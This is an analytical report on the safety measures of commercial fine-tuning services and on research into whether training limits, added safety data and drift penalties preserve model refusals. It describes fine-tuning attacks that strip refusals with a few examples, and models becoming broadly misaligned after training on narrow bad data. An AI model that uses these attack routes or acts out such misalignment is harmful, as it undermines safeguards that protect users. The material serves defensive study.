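Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. In July 2024, Bedrock began offering fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024), Bedrock makes a separate copy of the model for each customer, trains that copy and gives nobody else access to it.

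When Anthropic announced the service in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), it claimed that its fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". Anthropic didn't describe the technique or report any measurements of harmful outputs before or after fine-tuning. In the announcement's only experiment, which tested usefulness, fine-tuning Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums raised its accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%.

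The claim could well be true, but "preserves" might mean that no customer's file can raise the risk, that ordinary files rarely do, or that the technique helped in some internal tests. Each reading requires different evidence, and Anthropic's announcement included none for any of them. Qi and colleagues had already shown that both harmful and ordinary files could weaken refusals in other companies' models, so a before-and-after comparison on those kinds of file would have been an obvious addition.

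Bedrock also tests at least some fine-tuned models, though AWS mentions this only in connection with billing. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a customer may have to pay for a failed job if automated tests find that the model's responses conflict with the base model developer's licence terms and policies. AWS doesn't say there which models it tests, what prompts it uses or how many bad responses it tolerates. The charge is a small deterrent to repeated attempts. Azure lacks this deterrent because it waives the fee.

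It is also unclear whether Anthropic's 2024 statement applies to newer models. The statement mentions only the Claude 3 family, and AWS's list of training settings covers Claude 3, but Anthropic's example code for Bedrock names Claude Haiku 4.5 as the base model.

AWS makes a similar but more cautious claim about its own models. In the *Supervised Fine-Tuning* guide for Nova Forge, a service for building custom versions of Amazon's Nova models, AWS says it uses a "robust adaptation method" to minimise changes to the base model's protections. It doesn't describe the method there either. It warns that customisation can affect safety and makes customers responsible for testing their applications and deciding whether the results are good enough.

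### Amazon's optional data mixing

AWS opened Nova Forge to all customers on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Customers can mix their own examples with data that Amazon used to train Nova, including a category on safety and responsible use. This resembles the published safety measure of adding safety data to the customer's file.

The mixing is optional, and the customer decides the proportions. In AWS's example recipe for text training on the first generation of Nova, half the data comes from the customer and half from Amazon. Safety examples make up 1% of Amazon's half, and so 0.5% of the whole. If the percentages refer to numbers of examples, that is 50 in every 10,000. The share varies between recipes:

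| Example recipe | Safety data as a share of Amazon's half | Share of the whole mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0, text | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nova 2.0, text | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| Nova 1.0, text with images and video | 3% | 1.5% |
| Nova 2.0, text with images and video | no safety category | none |

A small share might still be enough to keep refusals in place, but AWS doesn't claim that the recipes have passed a safety test. It recommends mixing mainly to prevent overfitting and the loss of general abilities such as reasoning. AWS's *Nova Data Mixing* recommends 50–70% customer data for most purposes and 80–90% for a well-defined task with plenty of examples, at the risk of losing some general abilities.

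AWS advises customers who care only about their own tasks to start from the finished Nova model and train it on their own data, with no mixing. An insurer that wanted only good answers to claims questions and followed this advice would be running the kind of job in which Qi and colleagues found accidental damage.

AWS gives different advice to customers who also want good general performance. It tells them to mix in Amazon's data but start from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of Nova saved partway through its original training. This has a larger consequence for safety, because Amazon's safety training comes in the last stage and these checkpoints have had none. The mixture has no existing refusals to preserve, so the customer has to rely on its safety examples to teach the model to refuse. An assessment of the finished Nova model would be little help in predicting the result, because the job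 didn't start from that model.

AWS also recommends the early checkpoints to customers it has approved to relax its content moderation. A company might need looser moderation to discuss weapons or process profane text. AWS reasons that a model without safety training is easier to adapt to such needs. It keeps some controls, including those that protect children, in place for everyone.

### Tests left to the customer

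Nova Forge includes benchmarks that measure how well a model detects and rejects harmful content, and customers can use them to compare their version with the base model. This comparison would reveal some accidental damage, but only if the customer chose to run it.

Google Cloud's guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, as of July 2026, leaves even more to the customer, who uploads a file, chooses the settings and waits for the job to finish. The completed job returns an endpoint, an address to which the customer's software can immediately send requests. Each intermediate checkpoint can have one too.

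Google offers an automatic evaluation after training, but the customer has to request it and pick the metrics. Google's sample code scores the model's fluency. A model that had lost its refusals could still score very well, because it would write fluent instructions for picking a lock. Google's steps for creating a job don't include a safety test that the model has to pass. Google may run checks that it doesn't describe there, but a customer who follows the steps doesn't get a safety result.

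The difference from OpenAI and Azure matters most for honest customers such as the insurer. All of these companies can watch for misuse once a model is in service, but the insurer isn't misusing anything. Without a test before deployment, the insurer may find out about the damage only when one of its users asks for something harmful and gets it.

### When the customer takes the weights

OpenAI and Azure customers use their fine-tuned models through the provider's service. AWS handles custom Nova models similarly. It says customers import them into Bedrock as private models, and the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group notes that AWS documents no way to export the weights.

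Crusoe, a cloud company, fine-tunes open-weight models, whose developers have already published the weights, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and gpt-oss. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* reported in July 2026 that Crusoe trains LoRA adapters and gives customers the tuned weights in a standard file format. Customers can run the model on Crusoe's machines or download it and deploy it anywhere.

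Once a customer downloads a tuned model, Crusoe can't filter requests to that copy, withdraw it or apply later corrections. The customer can also train the model further and undo any earlier safety work. Crusoe records the data and configuration behind each tuned model, which might help someone trace a problem but wouldn't stop the model from running.

A host that returns weights can therefore act only before it hands them over, by checking the file, restricting the training or testing the result. These measures do less against malicious customers than they would at OpenAI, because a customer whose harmful file is rejected can download the same base model and train it elsewhere, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama.

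Tests of the finished model would still be worthwhile for honest customers. Before the insurer installed the model on its own servers, the host could warn it that the model's refusals had weakened.

The table below compares the services using the providers' documents or, for Crusoe, the news report. "Not described" means that the source doesn't mention a measure, though the company may still use it.

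| Service and date of its documents | Check on the training file | Settings open to the customer | Changes to the training method | Test before use | Where the weights go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | Not described | Epochs, batch size, learning rate | Not described | 13 categories; failures blocked | Stay with OpenAI |
| Microsoft Azure, November 2025 | Four harm categories | Not listed in the safety rules | Not described | Same four categories; failures blocked | Stay on Azure |
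| Amazon Bedrock, June 2026 | Not described | Epochs and learning rate; batch size for some models | Unnamed technique for Claude 3 (2024) | Automated tests; details unpublished | Private copy on Bedrock |
| Amazon Nova Forge, June 2026 | Not described | Many, including the data mixture | Optional Amazon data; unnamed "robust adaptation method" | Benchmarks the customer can run | Hosted on AWS; no documented export |
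| Google Gemini, July 2026 | Not described | Epochs, adapter size, learning rate | Trains an adapter | Optional, on the customer's metrics | Customer gets an endpoint |
| Crusoe, July 2026 | Not described | Configurable; details not given | Trains a LoRA adapter | Not described | Customer can download them |

### The permitted ranges and the reasons for them

Providers could in principle use their limits on training settings as assessed bounds. The published limits vary widely, even between models on the same service. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters*, and the Nova Forge and Gemini documentation.

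| Model and service | Epochs | Rank or adapter size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | 1–50 | No setting listed | Multiplier above 0; no stated maximum |
| Claude 3 on Bedrock | 1–10 | No setting listed | Multiplier of 0.1–2 |
| Nova Micro, Lite and Pro on Bedrock | 1–5 | No setting listed | 0.000001–0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 on Bedrock | 1–10 | No setting listed | 0.000005–0.1 |
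| Cohere Command on Bedrock | 1–100 | No setting listed | 0.000005–0.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite in Nova Forge | No stated maximum | No setting listed | 0–1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No stated maximum | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | Multiplier; no stated range |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No stated maximum | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Multiplier; no stated range |

Only Google lets customers choose something like the rank. It calls the setting "adapter size" and says that it influences the number of trainable parameters. If adapter size is the same as LoRA rank, sizes from 1 to 16 would mean training between 8,192 and 131,072 numbers for the 4096 by 4096 matrix in the earlier example. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, the same five sizes are available for preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

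Providers give quality and the cost of training as the reasons for their settings. AWS notes that more epochs cost the customer more and that a high learning rate can make training unstable. OpenAI says that a smaller learning rate may help avoid overfitting. Google Cloud says that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training, and that its default settings produced the best output in its benchmarks. None of the three cites safety, or the cost of serving the finished models, as a reason for its limits.

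Limits that exist for these reasons can change without anyone reconsidering safety. AWS describes the 100-epoch limit for Cohere's models as adjustable. The ranges also differ widely between the two Amazon services. Bedrock caps the learning rate for the first Nova models at 0.0001, while Nova Forge accepts values up to 1 for Nova 2 Lite, ten thousand times as high. Training at a rate of 1 would probably wreck the model, so that upper limit is very unlikely to have come from a safety assessment.

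The epoch limits also don't exclude the known attacks. The ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues used five epochs, which every range in the table permits. Their identity-shifting attack ran for up to ten epochs, but both models already complied with many harmful requests after five, so even Bedrock's cap of five for Nova would not have prevented it. The attacks might still fail today because the models are different and a service may reject the file or the finished model.

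OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned, so two jobs at the 50-epoch maximum add up to 100 epochs. According to its December 2025 documentation, Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million text examples in one Gemini job, a thousand times the 10,000 in the earlier illustration of assessed bounds.

OpenAI gives customers control over a setting that could serve as a safety limit. Besides supervised fine-tuning, it offers direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This method includes a kind of drift penalty, which discourages departures from the starting model. Customers can set the penalty's weight, called beta, anywhere above 0 and up to 2, so they can almost eliminate the penalty.

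To turn ranges like these into assessed bounds, a provider would have to fully assess models trained at the extremes, where training is likely to change them most. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this would mean assessing models trained with an adapter size of 16 on millions of examples. For OpenAI's models, it would mean assessing models trained for 50 epochs at the highest permitted learning rate multiplier. OpenAI's documentation gives no maximum for this multiplier, so OpenAI would first have to set one.

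## Do limits on rank, epochs and learning rate keep a model within assessed bounds?

Suppose that, for safety reasons, a provider accepts only jobs with a rank of at most 8, at most three epochs and a learning rate of at most 0.00001. These limits take almost no effort to enforce, and nobody has to decide which answers count as harmful. An auditor can confirm from the job logs that every job complied, without reading any customer's data.

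The rationale for the limits is also sensible, since less training usually changes a model less. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) found that models whose weights had moved further from their starting values tended to answer more harmful requests. In its tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful-response rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 3.7% with LoRA and 16.0% with standard full fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, compared adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16 and found that safety fell further as rank rose.

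A tendency is not enough to make these limits assessed bounds, however.

### Rank and the size of an update

The simplest possible update to a weight matrix has rank one:

ΔW = s·uvᵀ

Here u and v are vectors of length 1 and s is a number. For an input x, the update adds s(vᵀx)u to the matrix's output. This addition always points along u, but its length grows in proportion to s. With s = 0.01 the update barely changes the output, and with s = 100 it can be far larger than the rest of the output. Both updates have rank one, so both comply with any cap on rank.

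A cap on rank limits the number of directions. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) confirmed this for Llama-3.1-8B, where adapters of rank 4 to 20 each used as many directions as their rank. But the training process determines s, and the usual software makes a large s easy to reach. LoRA implementations multiply BA by a scaling factor, which in the original method is a setting α divided by the rank. Rao and colleagues used α = 256 for a rank-one adapter and α = 64 for rank-32 adapters. Under that convention, the multiplier is 256 for the rank-one adapter and 2 for the others.

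The cap also applies to each matrix separately, and Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices that an adapter would normally modify. According to *How Low Can You Go* (2026), LoRA trains about 81 million numbers on this model at rank 32 and still trains about 2.5 million at rank 1, the strictest possible cap.

A rank-one update, which changes each weight matrix along a single direction, may be enough to change a model's safety. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank-one updates to a 14-billion-parameter model were enough for the best results in both safety and reasoning. Those updates added safe behaviour, but if rank one is enough to add refusals, there is little reason to expect that removing them takes a higher rank.

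### Thirteen trained numbers

A provider could go further and cap the number of trained values directly. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tests how small this number can be before training stops working. Its method, TinyLoRA, builds the update to each matrix from fixed components and trains only the coefficients that combine them. Many matrices can share the same coefficients, so one trained value can alter the whole model.

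Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, since another table in the same paper lists 88.2% for the model before training and 91.8% for the 13-parameter version. The improvement was clearer on harder mathematics tests such as AMC23, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 30.0% to 54.5%.

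These results come from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training the insurer would use, did worse, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, because it has to absorb the details of every example answer.

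The experiments show that training very few parameters can change a model's behaviour substantially. The model could already do much of the mathematics, and training 13 parameters brought that ability out. Harmful knowledge that a model has but normally withholds might be similarly easy to bring out. However, the experiments measured mathematical ability rather than safety, so they don't show that training 13 parameters can remove a model's refusals.

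### What a limit on size would give

Since rank leaves the size of the update open, a provider might cap the size itself. For one matrix, this gives a real guarantee:

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input and ‖ΔW‖ is the largest factor by which the update can stretch an input. If ‖ΔW‖ is 0.01 and the input has length 10, the output of that matrix moves by at most 0.1, whatever the customer's data contains. The provider can measure ‖ΔW‖ during training and shrink the update whenever it exceeds the cap.

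A language model passes the result through dozens of further layers, and each can magnify the difference. In a simplified model with L layers, one changed matrix in each, and a maximum magnification of K per layer, the bounds combine as follows:

‖change in the final output‖ ≤ Σᵢ K^(L−i) ‖ΔWᵢ‖ ‖xᵢ‖

If a model has 32 layers, each layer's update contributes at most 0.001, and each layer can at most double a difference, then the bound on the change in the final outputs is about 4.3 million. These outputs are the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. To guarantee that no token's probability more than doubles, the provider would have to keep every score within about 0.35 of its original value. The 4.3 million bound is correct but too loose to show whether the model will refuse.

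The result is very sensitive to K. If no layer could magnify a difference by more than 10%, the same sum would be about 0.2, which would be useful. But K has to hold for every input a prompt could produce, and the matrices of a large model typically magnify some inputs many times over. Real differences usually grow much less than the worst case allows, but measurements on a sample of prompts can't guarantee this for all prompts.

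Learning rate and epochs also limit the size of the change to the weights, though only roughly. Most fine-tuning uses the Adam optimiser, which moves each trained number by about the learning rate at every step, as *How Low Can You Go* notes. Suppose the insurer fully fine-tunes a model on 10,000 conversations in batches of eight for three epochs. That takes 3,750 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 no weight can move by much more than 0.0375. Most would move far less, because successive steps partly cancel.

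This maximum is far too high to protect refusals. Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights and found that safety had disappeared at a noise level of 0.004, while usefulness declined only slowly. The insurer's job could in principle move each weight by more than nine times that amount. To keep the maximum at 0.004, the provider would have to stop the job after 400 steps, about a third of the way through the first epoch.

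Even that wouldn't be strict enough, because training moves the weights in a targeted direction, unlike random noise. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the five steps of Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack on Llama would move each weight by about 0.0005, an eighth of that noise level.

### Rank-one adapters and emergent misalignment

Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice. They trained one version with a single rank-one adapter and another with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. Every 25 steps, they asked each version eight innocuous questions 50 times each and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers. Misalignment rose sharply in both versions, so even limiting the rank to one did not prevent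 it.

Turner and colleagues also reported an abrupt transition during training, visible as a sudden turn in the adapter's direction. If the turn were a reliable sign of misaligned behaviour, a provider could watch for it and stop the job. Rao and colleagues found such a turn in the first phase of training but not in later phases, and it did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour.

Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the two versions also differed in learning rate, scaling factor and the number of matrices trained. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) came closer to isolating it in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B for one epoch on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original emergent-misalignment study, varying the method and the rank but keeping the data, starting weights and prompt format the same.

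The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time after low-rank LoRA training and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, and its learning rate was twice that of the main LoRA runs. Training at rank 1 also moved the model's internal features towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it.

Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code. In their account, training the adapter instead strengthens the model's existing persona, which also makes insecure code more probable. They say full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the habit without strengthening the persona, and they reject the size of the update as the explanation for the difference.

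If they are right, a cap on rank can make a broad side effect worse. The result is far from universal, though. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 24% of the time. The study covers one model family, and some results rest on a single training run. *SPQR* found the opposite relationship between rank and safety, in image models and with a different kind of harm. A provider therefore can't assess only a job at rank 16 and assume that one at rank 4 is safer.

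Few published studies vary rank while holding the data fixed, and even fewer measure the effect on safety. The studies discussed here used open-weight models much smaller than the largest commercial systems.

### Learning rate, batch size and weight averaging

The best evidence for limits on training settings comes from Kim and colleagues, who argue that much of the reported damage from benign data results from poor settings. They fine-tuned several small open-weight models on public instruction datasets and varied the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps. When they lowered the learning rate, they added epochs so that the model still learned the task.

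Lower learning rates and larger batches both reduced harmful responses. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model stays safe only while its weights are close to their original values, but stays useful over a much wider range. Large, noisy training steps can move the weights out of the safe range even when the task doesn't require it.

They also tested weight averaging, in which the software keeps a running average of the weights during training:

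average at step t = η × (previous average) + (1 − η) × (current weights)

The number η controls how much of the previous average remains. The table shows harmful-response rates after training on Dolly. WildJailbreak consists of requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

| Model | Test | Standard fine-tuning | Best settings found | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
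| Llama-2-7B-Chat | WildJailbreak | 57.5% | 48.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AdvBench | 63.5% | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | WildJailbreak | 83.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3 3B | AdvBench | 49.0% | 18.3% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 3B | WildJailbreak | 80.0% | 65.7% | 49.4% |

The improvement on plain harmful requests is large, and Llama lost little usefulness, so the insurer would benefit from these settings. The models still gave harmful answers to between 37% and 71% of disguised requests, though some of that may come from weaknesses they had before fine-tuning. The best settings also reduced Llama's response rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 80.5% to 74.8%.

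The results of the averaging are clearer than how it works. Kim and colleagues say that it retains knowledge from the original model, but they report their best balance of safety and usefulness at η = 0.25. At that value, the starting average contributes less than one part in a million after ten steps, so the formula alone would keep the average very close to the current weights. Either the software does something the formula leaves out, or the benefit has another cause.

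The customer's data mattered at least as much as the settings. Llama's harmful-response rate was 16.0% after training on about 15,000 examples from Dolly and 0% after training on 15,000 from ORCA, another instruction dataset. A provider that tested its limits only on ORCA would therefore see little need for them.

Limits on learning rate may also help other measures work. *AsFT* (2025) found that two defences that add safety data were effective only within a narrow range of learning rates.

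### Epochs and the number of examples

Capping epochs to limit harm assumes that harm increases as training goes on. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) noted that earlier studies disagreed about this. Qi and colleagues had found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, while another team had found that harm generally grew with more training.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) then ran a more systematic comparison in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on five benign datasets, at rank 16 or 64 and on one of two sets of layers. Each of the 80 combinations ran for five epochs. After every epoch, they gave the model 1,840 harmful requests and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to judge the answers.

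Harm generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell. By the fifth epoch, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. Kim and colleagues also found that, at a low learning rate, additional epochs reduced harmful responses from 15.6% to 8.6% without making the model less useful.

A cap of two epochs could therefore stop many jobs near their most harmful point. It would also rule out the slow, gentle training that worked best for Kim and colleagues. To establish assessed bounds, a provider would have to test models from the early epochs as well as the longest permitted job, because shorter jobs may not be safer and customers can sometimes deploy early checkpoints.

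Measurement problems weaken these findings somewhat. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard often labelled those answers unsafe. Whether a model seemed safer or less safe after training could also depend on the test. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. The published curves average over the two ranks, so they don't show the effect of rank alone.

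Limiting the number of examples looks no more promising. *Skin-Deep* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for seven models on small numbers of harmless examples. After ten examples, every model complied with at least 94% of harmful requests. Before training, Mistral-7B had complied with 84% and Llama-3.1-8B with 30%, but the other five had complied with 4% or less. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 0% before training to 4% after five examples and 100% after ten. More examples didn't always increase compliance, since Gemma-2-9B fell from 100% after 150 examples to an average of 68% after 200.

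Given OpenAI's minimum of ten examples, a cap strict enough to exclude the ten-example jobs in *Skin-Deep* would exclude every job on its service.

### When the harm comes from learning the task

Gentler settings can reduce accidental damage because the insurer's task doesn't require the model to lose its refusals. In emergent misalignment, the harm may be harder to separate from the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on narrow bad data. In most cases, the models that had learned the data better, as measured by lower training loss, behaved worse on unrelated questions.

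To look for settings that might break this link, they then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. None produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the data equally well. The test varied only the schedule and used only LoRA, so other settings might still do better.

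When a customer's data is flawed, a strict cap may therefore reduce the side effect mainly by preventing the model from learning it. That would be a good outcome if the customer knew about the flaw, but a customer who didn't would see poor results and ask for more epochs.

### Repeated jobs

Like epochs, rank and size can add up when a customer fine-tunes an already fine-tuned model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes how researchers run such a second job with LoRA. They merge the first adapter into the model's weights, attach a fresh adapter of the same rank and train again. After k jobs, the total change to a matrix is:

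ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₖAₖ

The combined update from k jobs of rank r can have rank up to kr. Five jobs at rank 8 can change a matrix along 40 directions, and 512 such jobs can change a 4096 by 4096 matrix along all 4096. If a cap limits each job's update to size c, the combined update can reach size kc when every job changes the weights in the same direction, as it would if a customer kept resubmitting the same file.

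A provider that holds the weights can limit the total change across successive fine-tuning jobs by comparing each new model with the assessed base model instead of the model the latest job started from. It can measure the difference between the two sets of weights and refuse further jobs once that difference reaches a set limit. A simpler rule is to let customers start only from the base model. An insurer that wanted to add last month's claims would then have to retrain on its whole file, which costs more but keeps every model one job away from the assessed one. Neither rule works if customers can download the weights and continue training elsewhere.

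The order of jobs matters as well. Rao and colleagues trained a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. In their first test, the good advice seemed to protect the model against the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. If a provider repairs a fine-tuned model and finds it safe, that finding doesn't cover the model after the customer's next job.

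### What the limits support for each kind of customer

Limits on settings are most useful against accidental damage. The provider can make a low learning rate and large batches the default, which should reduce the average harm to customers like the insurer. If the provider also assesses a random sample of ordinary jobs, fixed limits help keep that sample representative, because future jobs can't use settings outside the range it covered. The experiments described here can't replace assessing that sample.

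When an honest customer's narrow training data has broad side effects, the evidence doesn't support the claim that a lower rank usually reduces harm. One such side effect, emergent misalignment, appeared with a rank-one adapter, and in one careful comparison it was more common at low rank than under full fine-tuning. Fewer steps or a lower learning rate may help, but perhaps only to the extent that the model learns less of the data.

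The limits put no upper bound on the harm a malicious customer can do, since any cap that allows the insurer's 3,750 steps also allows a five-step attack. However, when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the ten identity-shifting conversations, both their best settings and weight averaging reduced the harmful-response rate to 0%, from 45.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. They tested only that fixed file, not an attacker who adapts the data to the new settings.

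## Do added safety data or drift penalties preserve safe behaviour?

Limits on rank, epochs and learning rate restrict how much a fine-tuning job can change the model, but the job still trains the model only to make the customer's answers more probable. A provider can add two other measures without anyone reading the customer's data. It can mix safety data into the customer's file, so that the model also trains on examples of safe behaviour, or it can add a drift penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model departs from the base model.

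### Mixing safety data into a job

Suppose the provider wants to protect the insurer's model by mixing safety examples into the training data. It draws them from a pool, which might contain refusals of harmful requests or good answers to everyday questions, and decides how many to add. The insurer has 10,000 conversations, so a 5% share means adding 500 examples. The training software places one after every 20 of the insurer's conversations and trains on the combined file as usual. Over three epochs in batches of eight, this increases the job from 3,750 steps to about 3,940.

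The objective now has two parts:

L(θ) = L_customer(θ) + λ · L_safety(θ)

Each part is an average loss per example, which is low when the model gives the desired answers a high probability. λ sets how much the safety examples count relative to the customer's. In plain mixing, λ is the ratio of safety examples to customer examples, here 0.05. A provider with only a few safety examples could give each one more weight, but the model might then memorise them without learning anything more general.

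How much a larger λ reduces performance on the customer's task depends on whether the two aims conflict. A model can learn to answer claims questions in the house style and still refuse to explain bomb-making, so the insurer should lose little. But if the customer's file consists of compliant answers to harmful requests, the two parts of the objective push the weights in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on λ.

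Both ideas predate the discovery of emergent misalignment. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues proposed adding a few hundred safety examples to a model's instruction training. In 2024, Huang and colleagues published Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, and adds a term that limits how far the weights drift.

### Measuring drift

A common drift penalty uses KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. If P(y) is the fine-tuned model's probability for output y and Q(y) is the base model's, then

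D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

Suppose there are only two outcomes, refusing and complying. The base model refuses a certain request 99% of the time and the fine-tuned model refuses it 90% of the time. The divergence is

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144

The divergence would be zero if the two models agreed, and about 1.61 if the fine-tuned model refused only half the time. With λ = 0.1, the penalty would add 0.014 to the objective at a 90% refusal rate and 0.16 at a 50% rate. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens at each position, so the software computes the divergence over all of them and averages it across the positions in the answer.

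A drift penalty discourages drift but doesn't cap it. Training will still make a change if it lowers the loss on the customer's data by more than it raises the penalty. The penalty therefore can't provide the proof described earlier, which requires a maximum divergence on every prompt.

The provider also has to choose the text on which to measure drift. If it uses the insurer's own conversations, the penalty discourages the style changes the insurer is paying for, and never directly compares how the original and fine-tuned models respond to a request for bomb-making instructions. If it uses a separate set of harmful requests, the penalty limits changes to refusals and has little effect on the insurer's answers. Experiments on drift penalties whose results seem to conflict often differ in this choice.

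### A comparison of measures for fine-tuning services

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared measures that a provider could build into a hosted service. In the 2026 revision, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on four flawed datasets of 5,400 examples each. One contained insecure code, and the others subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

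They mixed in 5% harmless requests with ordinary answers from WildGuardMix, a public dataset. They computed the KL penalty on the customer's data with λ = 0.1. This adds little overhead with LoRA, because running the same text with the adapter switched off gives the base model's probabilities. They also tried a penalty on the distance between the base and fine-tuned models' internal features, measured at every fifth layer.

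Two further measures push the model towards bad behaviour during training. Preventive steering adds a direction associated with an "evil" character to the model's internal features, so that training is less likely to move the weights that way. In inoculation prompting, the provider tells the model in a system prompt that it is evil. The provider removes the added direction or the prompt when training ends.

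The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with the 7-billion-parameter model first and the 32-billion-parameter model second.

| Measure | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 4.2 | 25.3 / 40.8 | 19.8 / 35.4 | 26.3 / 40.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 0.0 | 2.2 / 5.8 | 1.6 / 2.5 | 2.0 / 2.9 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 3.6 / not reported | 26.8 / not reported | 20.2 / not reported | 24.4 / not reported |
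| 5% random data | 0.6 / 0.8 | 2.3 / 3.2 | 4.4 / 11.3 | 1.4 / 5.3 |
| 5% selected data | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 7.9 | 1.3 / 5.7 |
| Preventive steering | 0.1 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 1.8 / 1.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9 / 1.6 | 16.5 / 4.5 | 9.8 / 5.8 | 17.9 / 6.3 |

Every measure helped except the penalty on internal features. Mixing worked less well on the larger model, but mixing in more data made up for this. With 50% selected data, the 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time on all four datasets.

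The "selected" data came from a method that Kaczér and colleagues developed. They scored each candidate example by how much less probable its answer was under misaligned models than under the aligned one:

score = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

Here L is the average loss per token, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones would score about 0.5. A model would get worse at predicting high-scoring examples if it became misaligned, so including them in training should discourage that change.

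Scoring used misaligned models that had not trained on the dataset under test, to simulate a customer whose data the provider had never seen. Examples selected with the legal, medical and security models, for instance, also reduced misalignment after training on insecure code. The provider would need to score its pool only once, and Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 80 for 100 customer jobs.

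Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out. Their best safety data therefore contained few refusals, and their questions tested for emergent misalignment, not for compliance with harmful requests. The results are encouraging for honest customers with flawed data, but they don't show that the insurer's model would still refuse harmful requests.

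### The cost to the customer's task

Kaczér and colleagues also measured how well each model learned the bad advice itself. This is an odd thing to want, but it tests whether a measure blocks only the side effect or blocks learning in general. On the medical dataset, changing the strength of the KL penalty and the share of selected data gave the following results for the smaller model:

| Measure | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
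|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
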